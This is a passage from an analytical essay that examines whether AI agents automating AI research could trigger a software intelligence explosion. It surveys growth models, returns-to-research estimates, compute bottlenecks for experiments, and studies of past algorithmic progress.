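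Epoch AI puts software progress at a factor of three to four a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement would take between eight and ten and a half years. To fit it into one year, research would have to average roughly eight to ten times its present speed. With α = 0.5 and the manufacturing estimate of σ, that is impossible, because research can speed up by a factor of at most about 5.

Davidson expects compute to matter little in the early stages if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Replacing thousands of researchers with millions of agents would increase labour about a thousandfold. By his own formula, though, that increase would already make research about 32 times faster if ρ = 0 but only about 10 times faster if ρ = −0.2. A tenfold speedup would only just meet his definition, and only if the company reached it at the start of the year and ideas got no harder to find during the year.

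## Whether the research loop would keep accelerating

A tenfold speed-up is one step in the loop. If faster research produces better software, the same chips can run more agents, and those agents may find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates these two effects with an example. One agent writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers contain enough progress to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run two agents. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two agents need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four agents need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of agents keeps doubling.

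Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5 months, then 1.1 months, and so on. At that pace, efficiency would double infinitely many times within eight months, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

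### A growth model of the loop

Economists describe this process with an equation for the growth of software:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, and R is research input, which combines labour and experiments. The exponent λ measures how well parallel work adds up, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses this model with median assumptions that correspond to λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. With those values, doubling research input makes software grow 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the level of software without adding research input makes software grow 16 percent more slowly.

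Suppose agents do all the research and experiments aren't a constraint. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many agents, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. With Forethought's values, each doubling would take 22 percent less time than the one before.

A fixed stock of experiment compute makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.55, a figure from the dispute over Anthropic's progress in 2026, and experiment compute has a weight of 0.45, so that R = L^0.55 × C^0.45. Doubling the number of agents then raises R by only 46 percent. The growth rate is proportional to A^(0.55λ − β), so progress accelerates only if λ is more than 1.8 times β, instead of just larger than β.

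If better algorithms also halve the compute each experiment needs whenever software doubles, R doubles too, and the condition is again that λ is greater than β.

The table compares how fast software would be improving after ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) with how fast it was improving at the start. It assumes λ = 0.6 and a labour weight of 0.55.

| Compute per experiment, each time software doubles | Speed if β = 0.25 | Speed if β = 0.4 |
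|---|---|---|
| Halves | 11 times | 4 times |
| Falls by 29 percent | 4.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Stays the same | 1.7 times | 0.6 times |

Progress accelerates in every row when β is 0.25, but only slightly if experiments keep needing as much compute as they do now. When β is 0.4, it accelerates only if experiments come to need less compute.

These figures assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and experiments. If σ is lower and the number of experiments is fixed, research input reaches the ceiling described earlier, and growth must eventually slow because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the number of experiments instead grows, but more slowly than the number of agents, experiments become the scarce input and R eventually grows only as fast as they do. In the table's middle row, the condition would then eventually become 0.5λ > β.

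### Duplicated work and coordination

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time make each other less productive. For example, two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment, and the second result adds little. With λ = 0.6 and no shortage of experiments, a thousand times as many agents would make research 63 times faster. If labour also had a weight of only 0.5 and experiment compute were fixed, the speedup would fall to about eight times.

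Faster agents avoid some of this loss because a single agent doesn't duplicate its own work, however fast it thinks. Forethought considers a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable agents, each thinking at 30 times human speed. By its formula, the extra copies make research 2.8 times faster and the extra speed multiplies that by 5.5, making research about 15 times faster overall. If the company instead replaced each researcher with 900 agents at human speed, research would be only about 7.7 times faster. A company might therefore choose fewer, faster agents even though, as Dean's example showed, this can reduce their total output.

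In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that even a constant λ is too optimistic, because it implies that a company could make research go as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. He gives the example of trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's output per worker within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

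Trammell adds another input to the model, which he calls parallelization technology: the tools and methods that let researchers divide a project, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. Useful research input is then the smaller of two amounts, the total research input and the amount that this technology can handle.

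One reason AI research needs new technology is that some steps of an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one may take faster chips or other advances. Another reason is that a million agents are useful only if they coordinate, which means making different plans, learning from each other's results and spreading themselves across promising directions.

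What happens to the loop depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once agents do the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input grows | The usual model applies |
| Slower than research input, but faster than AI technology as a whole | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

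AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of the same model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to learn to make their agents more varied.

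Trammell has no estimate of how low the limit is. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, we can't use past growth in AI research to estimate how many agents could usefully work together, because companies have never come close to the limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much each group achieves.

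A limit on coordination could also leave compute for experiments, since a company would gain little from running more agents than it could coordinate.

### Training runs that take months

Agents can't benefit from a new training method until the company has trained a model with it. If each training run takes three months, the company can produce at most four successive generations of models in a year. This doesn't by itself limit how much software improves in that year, since each generation can include many improvements. Four generations that are each 5.6 times better than the last would give about a thousandfold gain. The delay becomes an obstacle if each generation can discover only a limited number of improvements and finding more requires a better model.

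Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can also make training shorter. If training takes two months and researchers make it 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish in about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. It could also improve its agents without a full training run, through better tools, better instructions or brief further training. Companies choose how long to train partly by weighing speed against cost, and they would have more reason to finish early if models went out of date within weeks.

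Shorter training uses up efficiency gains that could have made the next model better. Forethought accounts for this in one version of its model by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical case where progress accelerates, the pace then doubles after about six doublings of software instead of about five. The estimated probabilities change little, by at most two percentage points.

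That version assumes that a company can keep shortening its training runs. If software progress became 30 times faster, a 90-day run would have to finish in three days. This might be impossible however efficient the algorithms were, because some training steps have to happen in order. The small effect in Forethought's model therefore doesn't settle whether training time would become a limit at very high speeds.

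### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can't yet observe the full loop, but they can measure how much more research each improvement has taken. Eth and Davidson define the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Once agents do all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If labour is the only input, r equals λ/β.

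Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. The estimates use the number of researchers in a field to measure research, so they would be wrong if the average researcher had become much better or worse.

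These estimates mainly cover efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to a range of about 1 to 4 to account for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because compute grew throughout the period the data cover. With more chips each year, researchers could run more experiments and look for algorithms at scales nobody had tried before, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

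The final range for r includes both acceleration and slowdown. Suppose agents' first doubling of software takes a month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, and progress then slows further. If r is 3, near the top of the range before the correction for fixed compute, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is reasonably likely if people don't slow it down, but they aren't confident either way.

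Forethought starts from the same estimate for image recognition and makes its corrections one at a time.

| Correction | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements continue after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
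| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The correction for experiments is smaller than the model's equation might imply. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and grew equally fast in the past, half of the growth in research input came from compute. Holding compute fixed should then halve r, from 4 to 2. Applying the remaining corrections in the same proportions would give a final r of about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial speed-up.

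Forethought reduces r by only a quarter because it thinks that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that companies can't run many more of these than before. If so, growth in the number of experiments can't explain much of the past progress, and losing that growth would slow research only a little. But experiments this large would also be hard to replace with ones that use less compute, and the research loop may need to do that later.

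### How Forethought's simulations work

Forethought runs its model many times, each time choosing random values for four uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up when agents take over research, the returns r, the losses from parallel work, and the distance to the limit of what software can achieve on fixed hardware. The simulations start when agents can do all of the research, and compute stays constant from then on.

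Forethought estimates that the initial speed-up in software progress would be between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers in a survey gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for the total effect, and about 28 times when asked about each source separately. Another estimate, based on how much researchers thought they would slow down with a tenth of their compute, was 21 times. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

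It reports results in years of AI progress at recent rates. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute, so when compute is fixed, three years of progress require six years' worth of software progress. A constant speed-up of more than six times would therefore fit three years of progress into one year, even if the loop never accelerated. The last column shows how often the initial speed-up alone would be large enough, given Forethought's range and ignoring any limit on software.

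| Amount of AI progress | Share of simulations | Share with a constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18 percent | 17 percent |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12 percent | 0 percent |

The one-year results are nearly the same with or without the loop, because simulations that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or approach the limit. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one therefore depends mainly on the assumed initial speed-up. Whether the loop accelerates affects the four-month results much more than the one-year results.

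With Forethought's median values, acceleration is weak even at the beginning, when each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. In the model, r also falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so an initial value of 1.2 drops to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, and progress slows from then on. If r starts higher, progress accelerates faster and for longer.

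The limit is very uncertain. Forethought assumes that software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient once agents can do all AI research. This range is based partly on an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, while training the first such agents might take 10²⁸. The rest comes from guesses about how much better than the human brain a learning system could be. Forethought cautions against putting much faith in the specific numbers.

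The simulations also assume that σ is 1. If σ instead matched the estimate from manufacturing, research could go at most about five times as fast as today. Six years of software progress in one year would then be impossible, and the 57 percent would fall to zero.

In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years while compute keeps growing, before agents take over the research completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 percent. Forethought thinks the chance rises because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

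### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether today's models could already keep the loop accelerating. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so each further doubling of efficiency requires roughly doubling research effort.

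The extra 4.5 points would therefore have to double research effort for progress to keep its pace, which is about 15 percent more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so using it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The observed increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude made no difference in February 2025, their productivity rose by about 9 percent with each point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but appears to be getting stronger.

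The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A fourfold gain in engineering also raises total research effort less than fourfold, because research needs experiments too. With a labour weight of 0.55, the 9 percent per point would fall to about 5 percent.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but the latest gains would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the effect of AI on research may have changed a lot in that time.

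The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, from Epoch AI, that algorithmic efficiency has been improving tenfold a year when all parts of training are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the same survey result would be above it. If research effort grew faster, the threshold would be higher.

Shortages can weaken the feedback even as models improve. Better models may help less with research if companies lack compute for experiments, inference for their agents, or people to do the tasks that agents can't. A lack of training compute or good data could also prevent better algorithms from producing better models. Cunningham and colleagues don't have to estimate each shortage separately, because the effects should show up in how much research improves with each new model. A strong effect measured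 today could therefore weaken later, once agents are abundant but experiments are still limited.

In an extreme case, fixed training compute could stop progress because a better algorithm would help only if the company had enough training compute to use it. Once new algorithms needed more compute than the company's chips could provide, agents could keep inventing them, but the company's models wouldn't improve. However, researchers who expected compute to stay fixed might look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, which companies have had less reason to do while their compute was growing.

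Over longer periods, revenue can add to the feedback because companies use it to buy more compute. In the model, the strengths of these loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 and revenue loops that add 0.5 would total 1.1. A software loop that is too weak to cause an acceleration on its own can therefore still contribute to one that includes new hardware. That acceleration would be slower than one from software alone, because companies have to wait for the hardware.

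### More tasks and cheaper agents

The models so far treat a smarter agent as equivalent to more agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The tasks that still need humans hold research back if agents use less compute per task but can't do more kinds of work. When agents learn more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same agents' time over more work.

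Tadepalli estimates the growth in tasks from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. He finds that with each doubling of this length, AI automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Part of the increase in length came from more training compute, so he counts only the 46 percent that he attributes to better software. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

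Returns to efficiency are much closer to the threshold. The central estimates are that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that the number of researchers at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. On the model's logarithmic scale, these estimates give returns of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the loop needs to keep accelerating.

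Tadepalli then draws random values from these ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws. He says this isn't the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and describe past AI development. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 percent of the draws, and the result depends more on the growth rate of efficiency than on everything else combined. Progress keeps accelerating in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those from the fastest fifth.

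Estimates of this growth rate differ widely. One, which Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open models, implies that AI becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at small and large scales, puts the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 2.6 times. His central estimate combines these with two others and gives half the weight to the one based on prices.

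The model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49 percent does not take into account whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. Tadepalli gives an alternative figure for the growth of research input that includes experiment compute, which has a weight of about two thirds and grows 3.7-fold a year. With this faster growth in input, his central estimate of the returns to efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

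The 0.80 applies if better software reduces the compute needed for each experiment as fast as it reduces the compute needed for each agent. If the number of experiments is fixed, only labour grows with the loop, and because labour has a weight of one third in this calculation, the returns fall to about 0.27. Even the top of Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth would raise them only to about 0.6. Counting new capabilities as extra agents, as Forethought does, would raise these figures. If it doubled them, the 0.80 would become 1.6, but the 0.27 would reach only about 0.5.

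## What past AI research shows about the need for experiments

Tadepalli's two results, 0.80 and 0.27, differ in whether they assume that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Some evidence on this comes from how AI companies chose between hiring people and renting chips as prices changed. Researchers have also published enough detail to estimate how much compute went into many of the methods in today's models.

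### How companies divided their spending between people and chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year.

Their method assumes that a company picks the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wants to do. With the production function described earlier, this gives:

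ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If you plot log(K/H) against log(w/r), the slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

The slope, which estimates σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after accounting for guesswork in the data. When compute became 10 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 30 percent more compute per employee. With σ that far above 1, a fixed stock of chips would not put an upper limit on the speed of research.

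### When experiments grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of these experiments is x × (research compute ÷ training compute), where x is 1 if researchers learn only from full-size tests and 1,000 if a test a thousandth of the size works just as well. In this version, the price of an experiment depends on both the size of the training run and the price of compute, and training runs have grown much faster than compute has become cheaper.

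An invented example shows why this matters. Over some period, compute becomes 1.3 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company doubles its staff and quadruples both its research compute and the size of its largest training run. Compute per employee has doubled after a small fall in price, which implies a σ of about 2.6. But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs three times as much relative to wages, and the company runs half as many per employee. Measured by these experiments, the same decisions imply a σ of about 0.6.

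With the real data, adding training compute to the equation lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the standard error is large enough that the true value could be zero, or even the 0.7 estimated for manufacturing. If σ were zero, a million agents would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

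Whitfill and Wu give one reason to take the lower estimate of σ seriously. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the model should have left the estimate roughly unchanged, but it fell. This isn't decisive, because adding a variable to a flawed model can also make its estimates worse.

When σ is below 1, their model allows runaway growth only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, so that even a fixed human workforce would make progress at an increasing rate. They find this fairly implausible. A company could get around this requirement for a while by holding its main models at a fixed level of ability and using better algorithms to run experiments with less compute. It could also raise x by learning from smaller tests, as Davidson suggested. If tests a tenth of the present size were enough, research could go up to ten times faster even if σ were zero.

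### Weaknesses of the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that their estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments never changes in the data. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and once it cancels, headcount is the only variable left to explain. A σ near zero therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount barely responded to the price of people relative to chips. That could be because researchers and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, or because these companies were hiring as fast as they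 could, whatever the wage.

The ratio has probably changed too. OpenAI's was nine to one in 2024 and probably higher in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, which use a narrower definition of final training.

Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Reliable wage data cover only DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and the other wage figures come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The figures for training compute cover only publicly known models and appear far too low. For OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, they imply about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of research compute, which would cost about $30 million at the prices used earlier, but OpenAI spent billions. The undercounting would change the slope only if the factor varied from year to year.

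Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar throughout, but changing the compute prices lowered the raw-compute estimate to below 1. That estimate's standard error was 0.12, so the true value could be above or below 1.

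The raw-compute estimate also doesn't account for better algorithms, which let each chip do more research. Suppose compute became 1.3 times cheaper relative to wages each year while algorithms tripled what researchers could do with it. The effective price of compute would have fallen almost fourfold a year, so the increase in its use would have been a response to a much larger price cut, and the estimate of 2.58 would shrink to about 1.3. This correction can't push the estimate below 1. It also doesn't affect the estimate with large experiments, because the main models that set the size of those experiments use the better algorithms too.

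Both estimates assume that companies can hire as many people and rent as many chips as they want at the market price, which is doubtful because both are in short supply. They also treat all labour as alike, so they can't show the effect of smarter or faster researchers. Cunningham and colleagues represent AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is the ability of the models, K is the compute that runs them, and γ is how much ability matters relative to the quantity of labour. Data on human headcounts can't be used to estimate γ.

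### The compute behind known methods

The published record of inventions avoids some of these problems because it shows directly how much compute researchers used. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used in pre-training (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each method, he went back to the original paper and estimated the total number of operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

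The table converts some of his figures into running time on one H100 at 25 percent utilisation.

| Method | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days |
| Rotary position embedding, which encodes the order of tokens | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 month |
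| Chinchilla scaling laws, a guide to model size and amount of training text | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 13 years |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 20 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains models to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 49 years |

A quarter of the methods needed almost no training to test. They perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to run a few training steps to confirm that they were faster. Some of these tests still needed many chips at once. The test of one 2021 method for dividing a model across machines used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

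Barnett calculated that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the methods he studied. He concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Among methods that needed training, however, the compute used in the original experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of these experiments roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, experiments for the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.2 million at the earlier prices. A company with 1.1 million H100s could run the experiments for about 24 such methods a day. If a million agents shared the chips equally, each could develop one every 115 years.

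This growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. In Barnett's data, papers that used more hardware also used more operations. He expects researchers with less compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take less compute to develop.

His totals also leave out a lot of compute, including the compute used for failed attempts that never reached a paper, earlier work that each method built on, and later studies that confirmed the method on larger models. If a lab tried ten ideas for each one it published, using the same compute for each, the compute per success would be ten times the published figure. The sample also excludes closed models and everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning.

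### Methods that pay off at scale

The transformer took two H100-days of computation to develop, but most of its value came later, when companies trained much larger models. Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute a model would need to do equally well without it. Josephson's tests used this measure.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions produced this gain. They first took a small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most components gave only small efficiency gains, such as 44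 percent for rotary position embedding and 17 percent for a newer activation function. Together with estimates from other papers, the tests at this scale explained a gain of less than 100 times.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. The LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, reads text one token at a time. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's lead widened with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the transformer's gain in this study at about sixfold for runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷.

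Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an amount of training compute typical of their 2023 comparison. At that scale, the transformer's gain was 352-fold. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which led developers to train smaller models on more text than an earlier rule had recommended, multiplied that gain by 3.7. All the changes that help equally at every scale together contributed a factor of only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 percent of it in logarithmic terms.

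This agrees with Josephson's finding that most past gains came from compute-dependent changes, and both results depend on the transformer. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the transformer gave only about a sevenfold gain, but noted that this could be too low if it also made it easier to use more compute.

The total is much less certain than the pattern. The 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than the biggest test, so small errors in the slopes cause large errors in the total. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the line is fixed to match the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

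### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage growing with model size using models of fewer than 30 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from two generations before the H100. So researchers don't always need a large experiment to identify a method that helps at large scale. They can test it at several small sizes and see whether the gain grows, which is much more informative than a single test. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which invention to test.

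The Chinchilla scaling laws would have been harder to find with small experiments alone. According to Forethought, the Chinchilla rule and the one it replaced work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of tenfold or more in the largest training runs. A series of tests that stopped at 10²⁰ FLOP wouldn't have shown that gain. The original study used a thousand times that much compute in total.

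Small tests can also favour methods that fail at scale. Forethought cites research showing that filtering training data helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. Researchers evidently still disagree about how large the gain is, even though the design is already widely used.

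Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, or about half a day on one H100. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Models trained on one collection, the Pile, did much worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better than the older collection at larger scales, because the older collection is so small that a large model would run out of new text.

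They also think their tests understate the value of better models. Large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on model design went into preventing this. A change that stops a run on thousands of chips from failing may bring no benefit on one chip.

Multiplying gains measured separately can also overstate the gain from combining methods. When Gundlach and colleagues tested four transformer improvements one at a time, the gains multiplied to 3.43, but making all four changes together gave a gain of only 1.33. In Patel and Han's tests, the separate gains from data and models multiply to about 44, while the joint gain was about 15. If a million agents each tested one change, their results could therefore suggest far more progress than all the changes would produce together, and measuring the actual gain would still require training a model with all of them.

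Tuning can also mislead researchers. Papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do. Researchers can also underrate a method. They long thought that SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse for transformers than the standard one, until others found settings that closed most of the gap. Abundant labour could help, because agents could carefully tune both the old method and the new one, but each setting they try requires another training run.

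Improvements to data may suit automated researchers better. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's point that researchers could have found many past data improvements by simply trying different data and measuring the result, which automated researchers could do in large numbers.

### Progress without larger training runs

These findings affect the estimates of software progress used in the growth models. Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' figures that, for developers whose training runs kept growing, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency every seven months. For a developer whose training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithms became 155 times more efficient, doubling every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the transformer.

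Halving the number of doublings would also halve r, the returns to software research. Forethought had already reduced r by about this much in its simulations, from 3 to 1.7, to account for researchers no longer being able to move to larger hardware.

The measured rate of efficiency growth even depends on which baseline is used. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with no new inventions. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, assuming a constant twofold gain over the latter. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be one old idea becoming more valuable as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that this could explain much of the measured gain, and says that relaxing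 some of the assumptions behind these estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

A fixed stock of chips would end this source of progress. But Forethought also suggests that if each increase in scale makes new methods worth finding, a company whose compute stops growing at a very large scale may have many methods that nobody has looked for yet. Past progress at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to how many remain. Forethought is uncertain about the overall effect on a software intelligence explosion, and has no good data on reinforcement learning, which it thinks probably also depends on scale.

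### Between the two estimates of σ

Barnett's growth rates suggest that both of Whitfill and Wu's models are too extreme. The raw-compute model doesn't link the size of experiments to the size of the main models, while the second model makes them grow at exactly the same rate. In Barnett's data, the cost of developing a method roughly doubled each year, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs rose 3.5-fold a year. So experiments became more expensive relative to wages, as they do in the second model, which gave a σ near zero. But they also shrank relative to the largest runs, which that model allows only if x rises. The comparison is loose because Barnett measured whole published projects, not single experiments.

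The spending data and the record of inventions both cover human researchers whose supply of chips grew nearly every year. Neither includes a company whose research labour grew a thousandfold while its compute stayed the same. Researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to learn how far they could shrink an experiment, and AI agents might be better or worse at this than people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much AI speeds up research projects from beginning to end.

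## Experiments that give agents a fixed research budget

Several groups have given agents a fixed amount of money or chip time and measured what they achieved with it. These tests are cleaner experiments than most of a company's own research projects. The problems are much smaller than those at a leading AI company, but outsiders can see how much the agents spent on tokens and on experiments, and whether either ran short.

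### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people make equal progress on the same problem. Agents usually do better at first because they find the easy improvements cheaply, but they run out of ideas sooner. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 is better value than a person for a $500 project and worse value for a $20,000 one.

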